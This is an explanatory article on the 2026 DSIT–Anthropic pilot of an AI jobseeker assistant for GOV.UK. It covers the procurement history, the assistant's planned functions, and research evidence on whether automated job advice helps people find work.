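# Design and intended functions of the GOV.UK jobseeker assistant announced in January 2026

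## The public bodies, job services and technology involved

On 27 January 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the American AI company Anthropic announced that they would build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The assistant would first serve jobseekers, giving them career advice and help finding work. DSIT added in the UK government's press release that day, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, that using the assistant would be optional and that it expected a pilot to begin later in the year.

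Other parts of government, not DSIT, run Jobcentres, pay unemployment benefits and employ careers advisers. DSIT and Anthropic wanted the jobseeker assistant to lead people to those services, so its usefulness would depend a good deal on how good the services were and how well they worked together.

### GOV.UK and the departments behind it

GOV.UK opened in 2012 and replaced separate departmental websites. People use it to read the rules (who can claim a benefit, how much notice an employer must give) and to use services such as passport renewal. Most of its guidance requires no account and looks the same to every reader, which suits someone with one clear question better than someone whose answer depends on their age, address, savings and health.

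Two newer products let the government tailor what people see. GOV.UK One Login is an account that people use to sign in to many services and, where a service requires it, to prove who they are. The GOV.UK app came out in July 2025 for England and Wales. Its users can save topics, find their local council by postcode and receive reminders. In its roadmap for digital government, the Government Digital Service promises app users who sign in with One Login guidance fitted to their circumstances. At the start of 2026, the Government Digital Service counted over 13 million people who had used One Login, across more than 120 services. It counted only 316,000 downloads of the app by the end of December 2025, when the app was still in public testing, so an assistant available only in the app would have begun with a small audience.

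The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and runs the GOV.UK website, app and account. In January 2026 it was part of DSIT, the ministry responsible for science and technology policy and, since 2024, for digital reform across government. GDS also built GOV.UK Chat, a separate assistant that uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a separate and far larger organisation, pays working-age benefits and the State Pension and runs the Jobcentres in England, Scotland and Wales. In September 2025 it also took over apprenticeships, adult skills and careers advice in England from the Department for Education. This left responsibilities awkwardly split, because the ministry that announced the assistant controlled the website, while DWP controlled most of what a jobseeker would look for there. DWP was also planning its own digital jobs and careers service.

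### Help that jobseekers could already get

The main benefit for people out of work is Universal Credit, a monthly payment that also tops up low wages. A person applies online and, if able to work, meets a work coach, a DWP employee who usually sees claimants at a Jobcentre. The two agree on a "claimant commitment", a list of what the claimant will do to find work. The coach gives advice and can refer the claimant to training, but also checks that the claimant has kept to the list. DWP can cut the payment of someone who has not.

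The National Careers Service offers free careers advice in England, whether or not people claim a benefit. Its website has descriptions of several hundred jobs, a skills questionnaire and a course search. People can contact its advisers by phone or webchat, and adults can also see one in person. DWP's separate Find a Job website lists ordinary vacancies, and another site, Find an apprenticeship, lists apprenticeships, which are paid jobs with training. Adults can also apply for Skills Bootcamps, free courses of up to 16 weeks that colleges and private trainers run with public money.

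A 23-year-old in Leeds who loses a warehouse job and wants to become an electrician has to claim Universal Credit through one service, search for an apprenticeship through another and look for college courses on a third site. Their work coach may not know much about the electrical trade. None of these services is especially hard to use, but it is difficult to know that they all exist, which to try first, and whether a choice in one has consequences in another. A full-time course, for instance, can end a person's Universal Credit.

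Ministers acknowledge that there are "still too many doorways and forms and too much jargon" in *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), a post on the UK government's jobs and careers blog. The post adds that the system can feel designed around processes rather than people. Its examples are a single parent who needs work that fits school hours, a professional who wants to change fields mid-career but does not know where to begin, and a young person who still wants guidance after starting a first job.

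Better signposting can help people find services they qualify for, but it does not help those whom the services turn away. In Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026), Helen Gray, chief economist of the Learning and Work Institute, a research charity, said that the government aims its help at people on unemployment-related benefits, so three in four young people who are neither working nor studying get little support. Her colleague Emily Andrews, in Vigar's *Responding to the latest NEET data, November 2026*, urged the government to open employment support to all young people, whether or not they claim benefits. The Milburn Review, a government-commissioned report on young people and work delivered in November 2026, went beyond signposting and recommended a local Youth Opportunity Service that would combine employment, careers and health support.

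Universal Credit follows much the same rules across the UK, but the Scottish and Welsh governments set their own careers and skills policy. Northern Ireland runs its own system for all of these, including the offices where people claim.

| Type of help | England | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | DWP | DWP | DWP | Department for Communities |
| Local offices | Jobcentres | Jobcentres | Jobcentres | Jobs and Benefits offices |
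| Careers advice | National Careers Service | Skills Development Scotland | Careers Wales | Careers Service |
| Apprenticeships | Find an apprenticeship | Apprenticeships.scot | Careers Wales | ApprenticeshipsNI |

The National Careers Service covers England, so the assistant would be wrong to send a jobseeker in Glasgow there, even if it described the service accurately. It would need the user's location before it could give much advice.

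### Unemployment in 2026

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two. Young (2026) reported in *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again* that 4.6% of the workforce was unemployed on that measure in July to September 2026, the lowest rate since April 2025. But vacancies also fell, to 690,000, a level last seen outside the Covid-19 crisis in September 2014. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published a month earlier, described the labour market as broadly flat, with smaller firms holding back from recruiting because of labour costs.

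Small changes in these figures deserve some caution because they come from a household survey. The ONS warned that short-term estimates vary a lot by chance, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). The people leaving the survey sample in this quarter also had higher unemployment than those entering it, which by itself could make the rate seem to fall.

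Unemployment is much higher among young people. Around the time of the announcement, in the three months to December 2025, 16.1% of the workforce aged 16 to 24 was unemployed, or 739,000 people. That was a ten-year high, but Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its 'highest ever' levels* notes that the rate was higher between 2009 and 2015. By the three months to February 2026, the rate had fallen to 15.8%, or 713,000 people, according to House of Commons Library figures in Student Times' *Youth Unemployment Rises Across UK as Job Market Tightens for Young People* (2026).

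A second measure covers everyone aged 16 to 24 who is not in education, employment or training, officially called NEET. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) gave the ONS estimate for July to September 2026 as 959,000, or 12.7% of the age group. Of these, 363,000 were looking for work. That is far fewer than the total number of unemployed young people, which also includes students who want a job. The other 596,000 were "economically inactive", meaning that they were not looking for work or could not start, often because of illness or caring duties.

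A tool for jobseekers best fits the 363,000 young people who were looking for work. Most young people outside work and education were not searching for a job, and Business Quarter noted that they may need other support before they can take one. Advice can help people find suitable vacancies sooner, but it does not create them, so the gain is likely to be smaller when employers have few to offer.

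### Anthropic, language models and agents

Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco, founded in 2021 by former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that the public can use through a chat service and organisations can build into their own software. GDS was already a customer when the jobseeker assistant was announced. It had built GOV.UK Chat on OpenAI's technology and later moved it to Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). DSIT chose Anthropic for the jobseeker assistant after a tender in 2025.

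A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. The model does not look up facts unless someone connects it to a source, so it can produce a fluent but wrong answer about a benefit rule that changed last month, for example. Builders of public services reduce that risk by retrieving the relevant official pages and passing them to the model with the user's question.

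A chatbot is software that holds a conversation with a user. Older chatbots followed scripts and menus, while most new ones use language models. The chatbot replies to messages, but the user has to carry out any next steps.

An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a search function or a form it can fill in. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or needs input from the user.

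If the former warehouse worker in Leeds said "I want to train as an electrician", a chatbot could explain how apprenticeships work and link to the official listings. An agent could ask about the worker's qualifications and how far they can travel, search the listings, and discard openings whose entry requirements they don't meet. It could then draft an application for the worker to approve, or look for college courses if no openings remained. An agent's mistakes can be more serious, because a person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while an agent with permission to act may send a form before anyone notices the error.

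The term "agentic" is used loosely and gives little indication of how much a system will do on a user's behalf. Anthropic described the jobseeker assistant as an agentic system that would go beyond answering questions by "actively guiding people through government processes", which is less than completing those processes for them. The Government Digital Service used stronger wording for its experiments with agents from March 2026, describing a move from providing answers to "curating next steps and completing tasks for you". It also plans to use agentic loops in GOV.UK Chat just to produce better answers, with no forms involved.

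### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Both partners presented the project as part of a wider programme, set out in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan at DSIT's request, and the government agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations. These range from building more computing capacity and opening up public data to attracting AI researchers and firms. One group concerns the state's own use of AI, for which the plan proposed a three-stage method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale".

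Scanning means keeping track of what AI can do and matching it to the problems that public services most need to solve, partly by talking to suppliers early. In the pilot stage, a department builds a prototype, or buys one through a quick and light procurement, then tries it on a limited group and evaluates the result. Scaling means spreading successful pilots across organisations, with money and senior backing. The method addresses a common problem in public-sector technology, where promising trials are not properly measured and never spread beyond the office that started them.

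A review for the government in January 2025 estimated that digital reform could bring £45 billion in savings and productivity gains, and the Government Digital Service was still citing that figure as its aim a year later. Small trials don't produce gains of that size, so the programme creates some pressure to reach the third stage.

Anthropic said that the jobseeker assistant would follow Scan, Pilot, Scale, a phased approach that would let the company and the government "test, learn, and iterate before wider rollout". A pilot is a real test only if its results could stop a national launch. Anthropic implied that the assistant would be improved until it was ready, without specifying what result would lead DSIT to stop. In January 2026 the project was about to enter the second stage, and DSIT had a supplier and expected a pilot within the year. It had publicly committed to building the assistant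 and trying it out, but not to offering it to every jobseeker in the country.

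## From memorandum to tender, February to December 2025

DSIT and Anthropic first put their shared plans in writing on 13 February 2025, almost a year before they announced the jobseeker assistant. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Such a memorandum records what two parties hope to do together and is usually not legally binding. Over the next six months, DSIT moved from these general aims to a tender for a specific product, changing the product's name, users and timetable along the way.

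### The memorandum

DSIT and Anthropic wrote that they were already exploring how advanced AI tools could improve the way people find government information and use services online. The government said it would prioritise the public's needs, privacy and trust. Both sides agreed to continue research with the AI Security Institute, the part of DSIT that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They also listed subjects they might take up later, including scientific research, the supply chain for AI infrastructure, support for start-ups, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work.

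The memorandum is voluntary and has no legal force. It specifies no budget, product or deadline, and does not mention jobseekers. DSIT and Anthropic agreed that it would not prejudice future procurement decisions, so it gave Anthropic no claim to later work. Anthropic's announcement said that the collaboration would focus on Claude, which the memorandum does not name.

In July 2025, shortly before the tender opened, DSIT signed an agreement with OpenAI similar to the one it had with Anthropic, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025). It also has one with Google DeepMind. In March 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan, a junior minister, listed none in the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but gave the GOV.UK assistant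 as an example of the work with Anthropic. The assistant seems to have grown out of the relationship with Anthropic without being an obligation on either side under the memorandum.

### DSIT sounds out suppliers

On 25 March 2025 DSIT published *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies*, a preliminary market engagement notice. Public bodies use these notices to tell suppliers about a possible contract and hear from them before writing the tender. DSIT had no obligation to buy anything afterwards.

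At this point DSIT wanted an agentic version of GOV.UK Chat. It planned to pilot AI agents in the financial year 2025/26 with people aged 16 to 34 who were choosing courses, apprenticeships and careers and, if the pilot went well, to offer the service to everyone in 2026/27. DSIT said it had already completed the Scan phase, in which it worked with AI companies to understand their technology while the GOV.UK app team researched what users wanted from personalised guides. It did not name the companies, but Anthropic was very likely one of them, since it had signed a statement six weeks earlier that it was already exploring online services with the government.

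DSIT promised "clear go/no-go gates" within and between the stages, where officials would decide whether to continue. Before a national rollout, the pilot would have to prove the idea valuable, technically feasible and deliverable. DSIT did not publish a measure for any of the three, and "valuable" is especially open to interpretation. A jobseeker tool could be valuable because people like using it, reach the right service sooner or find work sooner. A pilot could easily show that people like the tool without showing that it helps them find work sooner.

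In the notice, DSIT also said it wanted companies that were developing agents with their own large language models. It said the exercise would not be relevant to AI consultancies, or to firms that sell digital services, deployment, integration or licensing, unless they joined another bidder. Only a handful of companies in the world train the most advanced models, so this left out most of the firms that normally build software for the British government. DSIT nevertheless marked the opportunity as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the notice. Interested companies had six days to sign up for a 30-minute webinar.

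Going straight to the model developers is reasonable on technical grounds. An agent's reliability depends heavily on the model that chooses its steps, and a developer's engineers know that model's weaknesses and can report problems to the people who train it. But a developer has little reason to recommend a competitor's model. An independent firm could have tested several models on the same tasks and told DSIT which worked best, or whether a cheaper one was good enough.

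### The August press release and tender

DSIT had hoped to have a contract in place by 16 May 2025, but did not open the tender until August. It announced the plan on 16 August in the UK government press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. It asked leading AI companies to lend specialists to build a prototype with government experts over six to twelve months. The tool could help young people into work first and, if it passed each evaluation, reach the whole country from the end of 2027. Kyle said the government would move to each new step only if the technology was safe and reliable.

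DSIT published the tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), two days later. DSIT now called the agentic version of GOV.UK Chat "GOV.UK Companion" and described it as a virtual companion inside the GOV.UK app. It would give people tailored guidance on major life events, beginning with "(re)entering the workforce". The contract would run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, and DSIT could extend it to 1 April 2027 if the work needed more time. Bidders had 25 days, until noon on 12 September. DSIT put the contract's value at £0 and said it would choose the winner on technical merit.

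| | March 2025 notice | August 2025 press release | August 2025 tender notice | January 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Agentic GOV.UK Chat | AI agents, or "AI helpers" | GOV.UK Companion | AI assistant for GOV.UK |
| First users | People aged 16 to 34 | Young people seeking work or training | People entering or re-entering work | Jobseekers entering or re-entering work |
| Building and testing | 2025/26; contract from May 2025 to May 2026 | Prototype in 6 to 12 months | October 2025 to October 2026, extendable to April 2027 | Pilot expected later in 2026 |
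| National rollout | 2026/27 | From the end of 2027 | No date | No date from Anthropic |

The change of users matters more than the change of name. People re-entering work include a 45-year-old parent returning after years of childcare and a 60-year-old man whose factory has closed, both outside the original age range. School leavers mostly need to compare courses and apprenticeships, while older jobseekers are more likely to ask how a part-time job would affect their benefits, or how to change trades with a bad back. DSIT made the assistant useful to more people by dropping the age limit, but this also meant the assistant would have to answer a wider range of questions correctly in its first trial.

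The national rollout moved back by at least nine months, from the 2026–27 financial year to the end of 2027. The new dates were more realistic because, even if DSIT used the full extension, it would have about eight months between the end of the pilot contract and the earliest national launch. That was enough time to study the results and perhaps hold another tender. The March timetable had left no gap, because the rollout year began before the pilot contract ended.

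DSIT had also separated the new product from GOV.UK Chat, which it had originally planned to upgrade. GDS kept developing GOV.UK Chat and later launched it in the same app. A jobseeker could therefore have two government assistants on one phone, and DSIT did not explain in the tender notice which tasks each was for.

### Who would own it

In the August press release the government said that it would "maintain ownership of the product into the future". An AI assistant includes a language model, the software around it, and the test questions that developers use to check its answers. The software gives the model its instructions, connects it to GOV.UK and other services, and stores what users have told it. The government could own everything except the model, which companies like Anthropic normally rent out rather than sell. DSIT did not specify in either notice which parts it meant to own,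 or what would happen if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model.

*Electronic Government*, a written answer to a parliamentary question in October 2025, described GOV.UK Chat as entirely the work of civil servants at GDS (Lloyd, 2025). They compared models on performance, security, data protection and cost. Because GDS controlled the surrounding software, it could switch from OpenAI's models to Claude without starting again.

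The same change would probably take more work with an agent. In a question-answering tool, developers mainly need to check that the new model's answers are as good as the old one's. With an agent, they also have to check the steps it chooses, because a new model can behave differently at each one. The supplier's engineers would have spent a year fitting the software to their own model. Owning the code would give GDS the right to switch, but it would also need staff who understood the system well enough to do it.

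### A year of unpaid work

The £0 meant that the winner would run a 12-month pilot without pay, with a "clear pathway to production deployment", according to *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) by techUK, a trade association for British technology companies. Paid contracts for other companies would probably follow, covering work such as integration, security, accessibility, data engineering and evaluation, but these were still subject to approval and techUK described them as unconfirmed.

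The "clear pathway" in techUK's description of the tender made a rollout sound more likely than DSIT had in March, when it promised go/no-go gates at which it might end the project. The description is consistent with the gates if "pathway" means only that DSIT knew what the next step would be. But techUK was promoting the tender to its members, and a company that gives away a year of its engineers' time will want to hear that a national service comes next.

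The government stood to gain engineers it could rarely afford to hire, and could find out whether agents work on public services before spending much money on them. If the pilot failed, it could stop without having to explain a large bill. GDS still had to supply staff, connect its systems and evaluate the results, but those costs are small compared with a major software contract.

The company would spend a year inside the team that runs a national government's website, which is access it could not easily buy. It would learn how GOV.UK's systems fit together and which mistakes officials worry about most. It could also show the result to other governments. techUK told large AI companies that the winner could set the template for AI-powered public services worldwide. All this would cost the company a few engineers' salaries, a modest amount for a business that hopes to sell to dozens of governments.

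The same terms made it hard for smaller companies to compete, because a company with 20 employees cannot lend several of them to the government for a year with no income from the work. Even techUK acknowledged that the unpaid terms limited participation, and pointed small firms towards the paid contracts that might come later. Small firms were still legally free to bid. Under the rules in the UK government's *Guidance on Below-Threshold Contracts* (2026), which cover contracts too small for the full procurement regime, officials generally cannot screen out bidders for lack of experience or money before they submit a tender. DSIT could have made it easier for small firms to compete by paying two or three teams a fixed fee to build rival prototypes, though GDS would then have had to supervise all of them.

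In August 2025, while bidding was open, Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* (2025) already named Anthropic as a supplier to GOV.UK Chat. GDS had therefore already used models from at least two likely bidders, Anthropic and OpenAI.

A larger worry is that when the free period ends, the department may find it easier to pay the current supplier to continue than to hold a fair competition. By then, the supplier will be the only company that knows the system, and officials will have a year of evidence about only that company's model.

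This has happened before in Britain. In March 2022 the department responsible for housing accepted six months of free help from Palantir, an American data company, to build the main data system for the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme* (2023) reports that in September 2022 the department gave Palantir a 12-month contract worth £4.5 million without competition, despite doubting that this was the best value. When officials looked into moving to another system, they feared delays, faults and extra costs that might affect the checks protecting refugees. They extended the contract for another year at £5.5 million. Meanwhile, the government's chief commercial officer had written to Palantir to object to companies offering free or nearly free services to gain a foothold.

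Dark (2026) wrote in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* that the department had since replaced Palantir's system with its own. Dark is co-director of Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's public contracts, but the claim that the change saved millions of pounds is the ministry's own. The episode suggests that a deal that starts free can become expensive for several years without tying a government to the supplier permanently.

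DSIT was in a better position than the housing department. It invited bids before the free work began, although the rules for small contracts would have let it pick a company without doing so. The assistant was also an addition to existing services, so if the pilot ended, jobseekers would still have their work coaches and the existing websites. The Ukraine scheme could not safely lose its data system while refugees were arriving. Ending the assistant would become harder after a national launch, once people relied on it and it held information about them.

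Procurement law also offers some protection. Officials can alter a small contract quite freely, but if a change would take its value over the legal threshold, the stricter rules for large public contracts apply. DSIT therefore could not fund the national rollout just by adding several million pounds to a £0 contract. In March 2025 it had also referred to a separate tender for the Scale phase. An open competition at that point would answer much of the objection, even if the first supplier began with an advantage.

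It is less certain that such a contest would take place. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reported that public bodies had signed more than 280 AI contracts without a competitive process since Labour came to power. The group campaigns on public contracts, and the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in its data. Even so, the figures suggest that a department may not seek rival bids even when it could.

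The price after a free period is also hard to predict. Anthropic had offered Claude to US federal agencies for $1 per user. In October 2026, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a new deal would replace this with charges based on how much text the models process, at 40% below the normal price. Agencies did not have to commit to a minimum purchase, so they could still leave, but they had come to depend on promotional prices. Charging by use would matter a good deal for a public assistant, because an agent may call its model many times to deal with one request, and costs would rise with every new user.

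### The missing award notice

In March 2026 the public procurement record for DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) contained only the March and August 2025 notices, with no award notice linking the tender to the January 2026 announcement.

This is not suspicious in itself. Central government must publish the details of small contracts only when they are worth at least £12,000, including VAT. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a written answer by the minister for digital government, gives the same figure and includes the winning supplier among the details published. A £0 contract falls below that threshold, so DSIT could sign one without announcing who had won.

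The claim that Anthropic won this tender is therefore an inference, though a strong one. In January 2026 Anthropic said that DSIT had "selected" it to help build and pilot an assistant, which would first support people "entering or re-entering the workforce". That is almost exactly the life event in the tender notice. The assistant was to be agentic, and Anthropic's engineers would work at GDS, the body for which DSIT had sought a supplier. PublicTechnology also quoted DSIT in January describing a plan to "use AI agents for national government services", the same words DSIT had used in August.

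In another written answer, given on the same day in March 2026 and under the same title, Murray told Parliament that GDS was already carrying out the pilot and would finish it soon. This timing also fits better with work starting under a contract in autumn 2025 than after the January announcement.

However, Anthropic traced the project to the February memorandum without mentioning a tender, and the name "Companion" had disappeared. Neither is strong evidence of a separate deal, because companies often prefer to talk about partnerships and governments often rename products before launch. It would be stranger if DSIT had held a competition for an agentic GOV.UK assistant for people returning to work and then chosen Anthropic for the same job by another route.

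The notice is missing, and DSIT has not published how many companies bid, how it scored them or whether it appointed anyone besides Anthropic, although it had invited "suitable organisations" in the plural. It is also unclear whether the final contract kept the unpaid terms. Anthropic did not mention payment when it announced the project.

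## January 2026: what the assistant was meant to do for jobseekers

DSIT's tender had asked for tailored guidance on entering or re-entering work. The project became public on 27 January 2026, when DSIT covered it briefly in a press release that was mostly about AI specialists whom Meta was paying to work on public services. The government promised jobseekers "custom career advice and help to lock down a job", and named no other functions. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026), a report for civil servants published the next day, described the assistant only in the same phrases.

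Anthropic gave a fuller list, writing that the assistant would offer personalised career advice, help people get training, explain the support available and send people to the right services for their circumstances. The assistant would also remember earlier conversations. Neither partner published a sample conversation or named the services the assistant would connect to, so the existing services are the best guide to what each function could involve.

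### Four functions

**Career advice** means helping a person choose what kind of work to look for. Someone who has spent ten years on a supermarket till might ask what else they could do. A useful answer would name a few occupations, explain how their experience fits, and give the usual pay and entry requirements. The National Careers Service's job descriptions and skills questionnaire already cover much of this, and a language model could apply that material to what the person has said about themselves.

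But those descriptions are the same for every reader and don't show which employers near the user are hiring. To show that, the assistant would need vacancy listings, such as those on Find a Job. DSIT and Anthropic both said it would help people find work, but neither said it would search for vacancies. This is the most important gap in the list because, in experiments, specific suggestions have helped jobseekers much more than general coaching.

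**Access to training** could range from naming a course to enrolling someone on it. In England the assistant could draw on the National Careers Service's course search, Find an apprenticeship and the lists of Skills Bootcamps. UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), a written answer from September by the DWP minister Andrew Western, mentions two other schemes: sector-based work academies, which combine training with a work placement, and the AI Skills Boost, which offers free AI training to every adult in the UK.

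Each scheme has its own rules, so the assistant would have to ask about age, qualifications, benefits and location before recommending one. It would also need to check whether a course still had places, but colleges and private trainers may record that only in their own systems. Anthropic did not say whether the assistant would do this, or whether it would warn people when a course could end their Universal Credit. Without that warning, a recommendation could leave someone worse off.

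**Explaining support** is close to what GOV.UK Chat does. It links each answer to its source pages so that users can check the facts, according to the UK government's *About GOV.UK Chat*. It can explain, for example, that people with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot get Universal Credit. Anthropic promised "individually-tailored support", which suggests something more ambitious, such as telling a person with £9,000 in savings and a partner in part-time work roughly how much they would receive. That answer would be far more useful but harder for the user to check, and the assistant would need correct details about the household and a reliable way to calculate the amount. Anthropic did not say how far the tailoring would go.

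**Routing** means sending users to the service that fits their circumstances. In its simplest form, the assistant would ask a few questions and give a link. A better version would also pass on the answers so that users didn't have to retype them, but DWP, colleges and the Scottish and Welsh governments would have to agree to accept those answers. Anthropic promised only that the assistant itself would remember what users had told it.

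Anthropic also did not say what the assistant would tell people when no service fitted them, which can happen to young people who claim no benefits.

Wrongly telling someone that they cannot get Universal Credit is a much worse routing mistake than sending them to the wrong careers website, which wastes ten minutes. They may delay claiming and lose several weeks' income, because payments usually count from the date of the claim.

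### Guiding, acting and deciding

In August 2025, DSIT had advertised more active help from AI agents, which it said could deal with public services on people's behalf, "from filling in forms to completing applications and booking appointments". The January announcement included none of those tasks.

| Task | DSIT, August 2025 | DSIT, January 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
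| Help finding work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education, apprenticeships or training | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Explaining available support | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Routing to the right service | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Filling in forms | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Completing applications | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Booking appointments | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

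The plans for jobseekers were scaled back less than it seems. The August examples about work were already forms of guidance: choosing the next step in education, finding a suitable apprenticeship and getting career advice. DSIT's concrete examples of an agent doing paperwork were about moving home, such as changing the address on a driving licence or registering someone with a new doctor. DSIT never specifically promised that an agent would fill in a benefit claim.

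DSIT did not announce in January that it had dropped tasks such as form-filling, and both partners still described the project in terms of agents. This probably means that the pilot would start with guidance and might add form-filling if the guidance worked.

An assistant that guides someone through a Universal Credit claim explains what a question about housing costs means and which documents to find, while the claimant fills in the form. An assistant that acts for the claimant fills in the form itself and perhaps sends it. DWP then decides whether the person is entitled to the benefit and how much to pay, and the claimant can challenge that decision. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic suggested that the assistant would decide claims.

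Limiting the assistant to guidance avoids some serious problems. For example, if an agent entered the wrong rent on a form, DSIT, DWP and the claimant would have to settle whose mistake it was. But guidance leaves the user to fill in the form, which is the most tedious part, and people who struggle with forms will gain less from it than people who only needed to know which form to use.

Guidance can also have much the same effect as a decision. A person who reads that they probably don't qualify may never apply, and then they have no refusal to appeal against. An assistant that only gives advice could still keep people from money they are owed, so DSIT would need to test its eligibility advice as strictly as it would test an agent that submits claims.

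### Does online advice help people find work?

Economists have tested automated job advice since 2013, using simpler tools than language models. In one of the earliest trials, Belot, Kircher and Muller (*Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, 2019) recruited about 300 unemployed people in Edinburgh, most of them at Jobcentres, and invited them to search for real vacancies in a university computer room once a week for 12 weeks.

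For the first three weeks, everyone used an ordinary search page. After that, half could use a new page that asked for their preferred occupation and suggested related ones. Some suggestions were jobs that people in that occupation often move into, according to British and Danish records, and others were jobs that needed similar skills. One click then brought up vacancies in all of these occupations, and coloured maps showed where there were many jobs per jobseeker. The page cost £20,000 to design.

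The group that received suggestions got 44% more interviews than the comparison group. Participants had been averaging about 0.6 interviews a week, so this is roughly one extra interview a month. The result is only weakly significant, because chance alone could produce a difference that large almost one time in ten if the suggestions had no effect.

The gain came from people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations. Their interviews roughly doubled, and the gain was largest among those who had also been out of work for more than 80 days. People who already searched widely became more selective when they saw the suggestions and got no more interviews than before. These subgroups were small, and one participant with an exceptional number of interviews inflated one of the estimates.

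The experiment did not establish whether the suggestions affected employment, even though interviews increased. By the end, 22% of the people offered suggestions had found work, against 28% of the others. That gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not know what had happened to another 15% of participants. They calculated that they would have needed about 3,800 people in each group to detect a 44% rise in the rate of finding work, compared with 70 for the same rise in interviews.

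*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) describes a later trial that added similar suggestions to the job search site of a company running a government employment programme in Greater Manchester. Participants had been out of work for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. Because some had never had a job, the researchers added a list of 18 common occupations that need no qualifications.

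Among the 800 people who used the site to search, those who received suggestions were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to find a job that lasted at least six months. In the comparison group, 16% had found one after ten months. The share who earned at least £3,415, equal to six months of part-time work at the minimum wage, rose by about 3 percentage points from 8%. Both results were again significant only at the 10% level. Only people who had been unemployed for more than 18 months benefited measurably.

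About 600 people in the programme registered on the site but never searched there. When the researchers included them, the gains shrank a little and were no longer statistically significant. DSIT should expect the same problem with an optional assistant, since many of those invited to use it may never open it.

Even so, gains of this size are impressive for something that costs almost nothing per extra user. Belot and colleagues compared them with a face-to-face programme in Geneva, which had a similar effect in its first year and cost about 1,000 Swiss francs per person per month for the first six months. That programme's effect had disappeared by the second year.

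Other experiments give more support to specific suggestions. Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, sent people in occupations with few vacancies a message that suggested alternatives and compared their prospects. Among unemployed people in persistently weak occupations, employment, hours and income all rose by 5% to 6% after 18 months. In a trial with more than 1,250 participants, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that job recommendations tended to help people find work. Skills-based recommendations helped most when people had little experience or had been in a job that suited them badly. Many people entering or re-entering work are in that position, and a conversation could be a good way to find out what skills they have.

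General coaching has a poorer record. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment*, tested Bob Emploi, a French website that a charity built with access to data from the public employment agency. It gave automated, personalised advice on how and where to look for work, but the researchers wrote in a VoxEU column that it carried no job listings.

The trial included 212,277 people, and the researchers encouraged just over half of them to use the site. Those people felt more supported and slightly changed some of their search methods. They did not find more work over the next 18 months, either overall or in any subgroup, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggested that digital coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations.

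As described, Anthropic's four functions look more like Bob Emploi than like the tools in Edinburgh and Manchester. The French site offered roughly the same personalised advice, explanations and routing, and its users liked it. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model can hold a conversation and respond to details that a website from 2016 could not. But the French result is a good reason for DSIT to connect the assistant to live vacancies from the start.

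Advice to look more widely is wrong for some people. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) identified a large group of pessimistic jobseekers who mainly searched too little and aimed too low. Suggesting ten more occupations will not help someone who thinks nobody will hire them. In principle, an assistant could notice this pessimism in conversation and respond differently, which a fixed list cannot do. That would be an advantage of a language model over the older tools, if DSIT's tests showed that it worked.

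### When many people get the same advice

Most of these trials advised only a small share of an area's jobseekers. A national service could reach most of them, and a Danish experiment suggests that reaching a larger share changes the result.

*Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, by Steffen Altmann and three other economists in IZA World of Labor, describes an experiment on the website of Denmark's public employment agency. The economists added personalised information about vacancies and alternative occupations to the site, and varied the share of jobseekers who saw it from one area to another. Where fewer than half saw it, the working hours and earnings of those who did rose by more than 5%. Where more than three-quarters saw it, those who did fared no better than those who did not.

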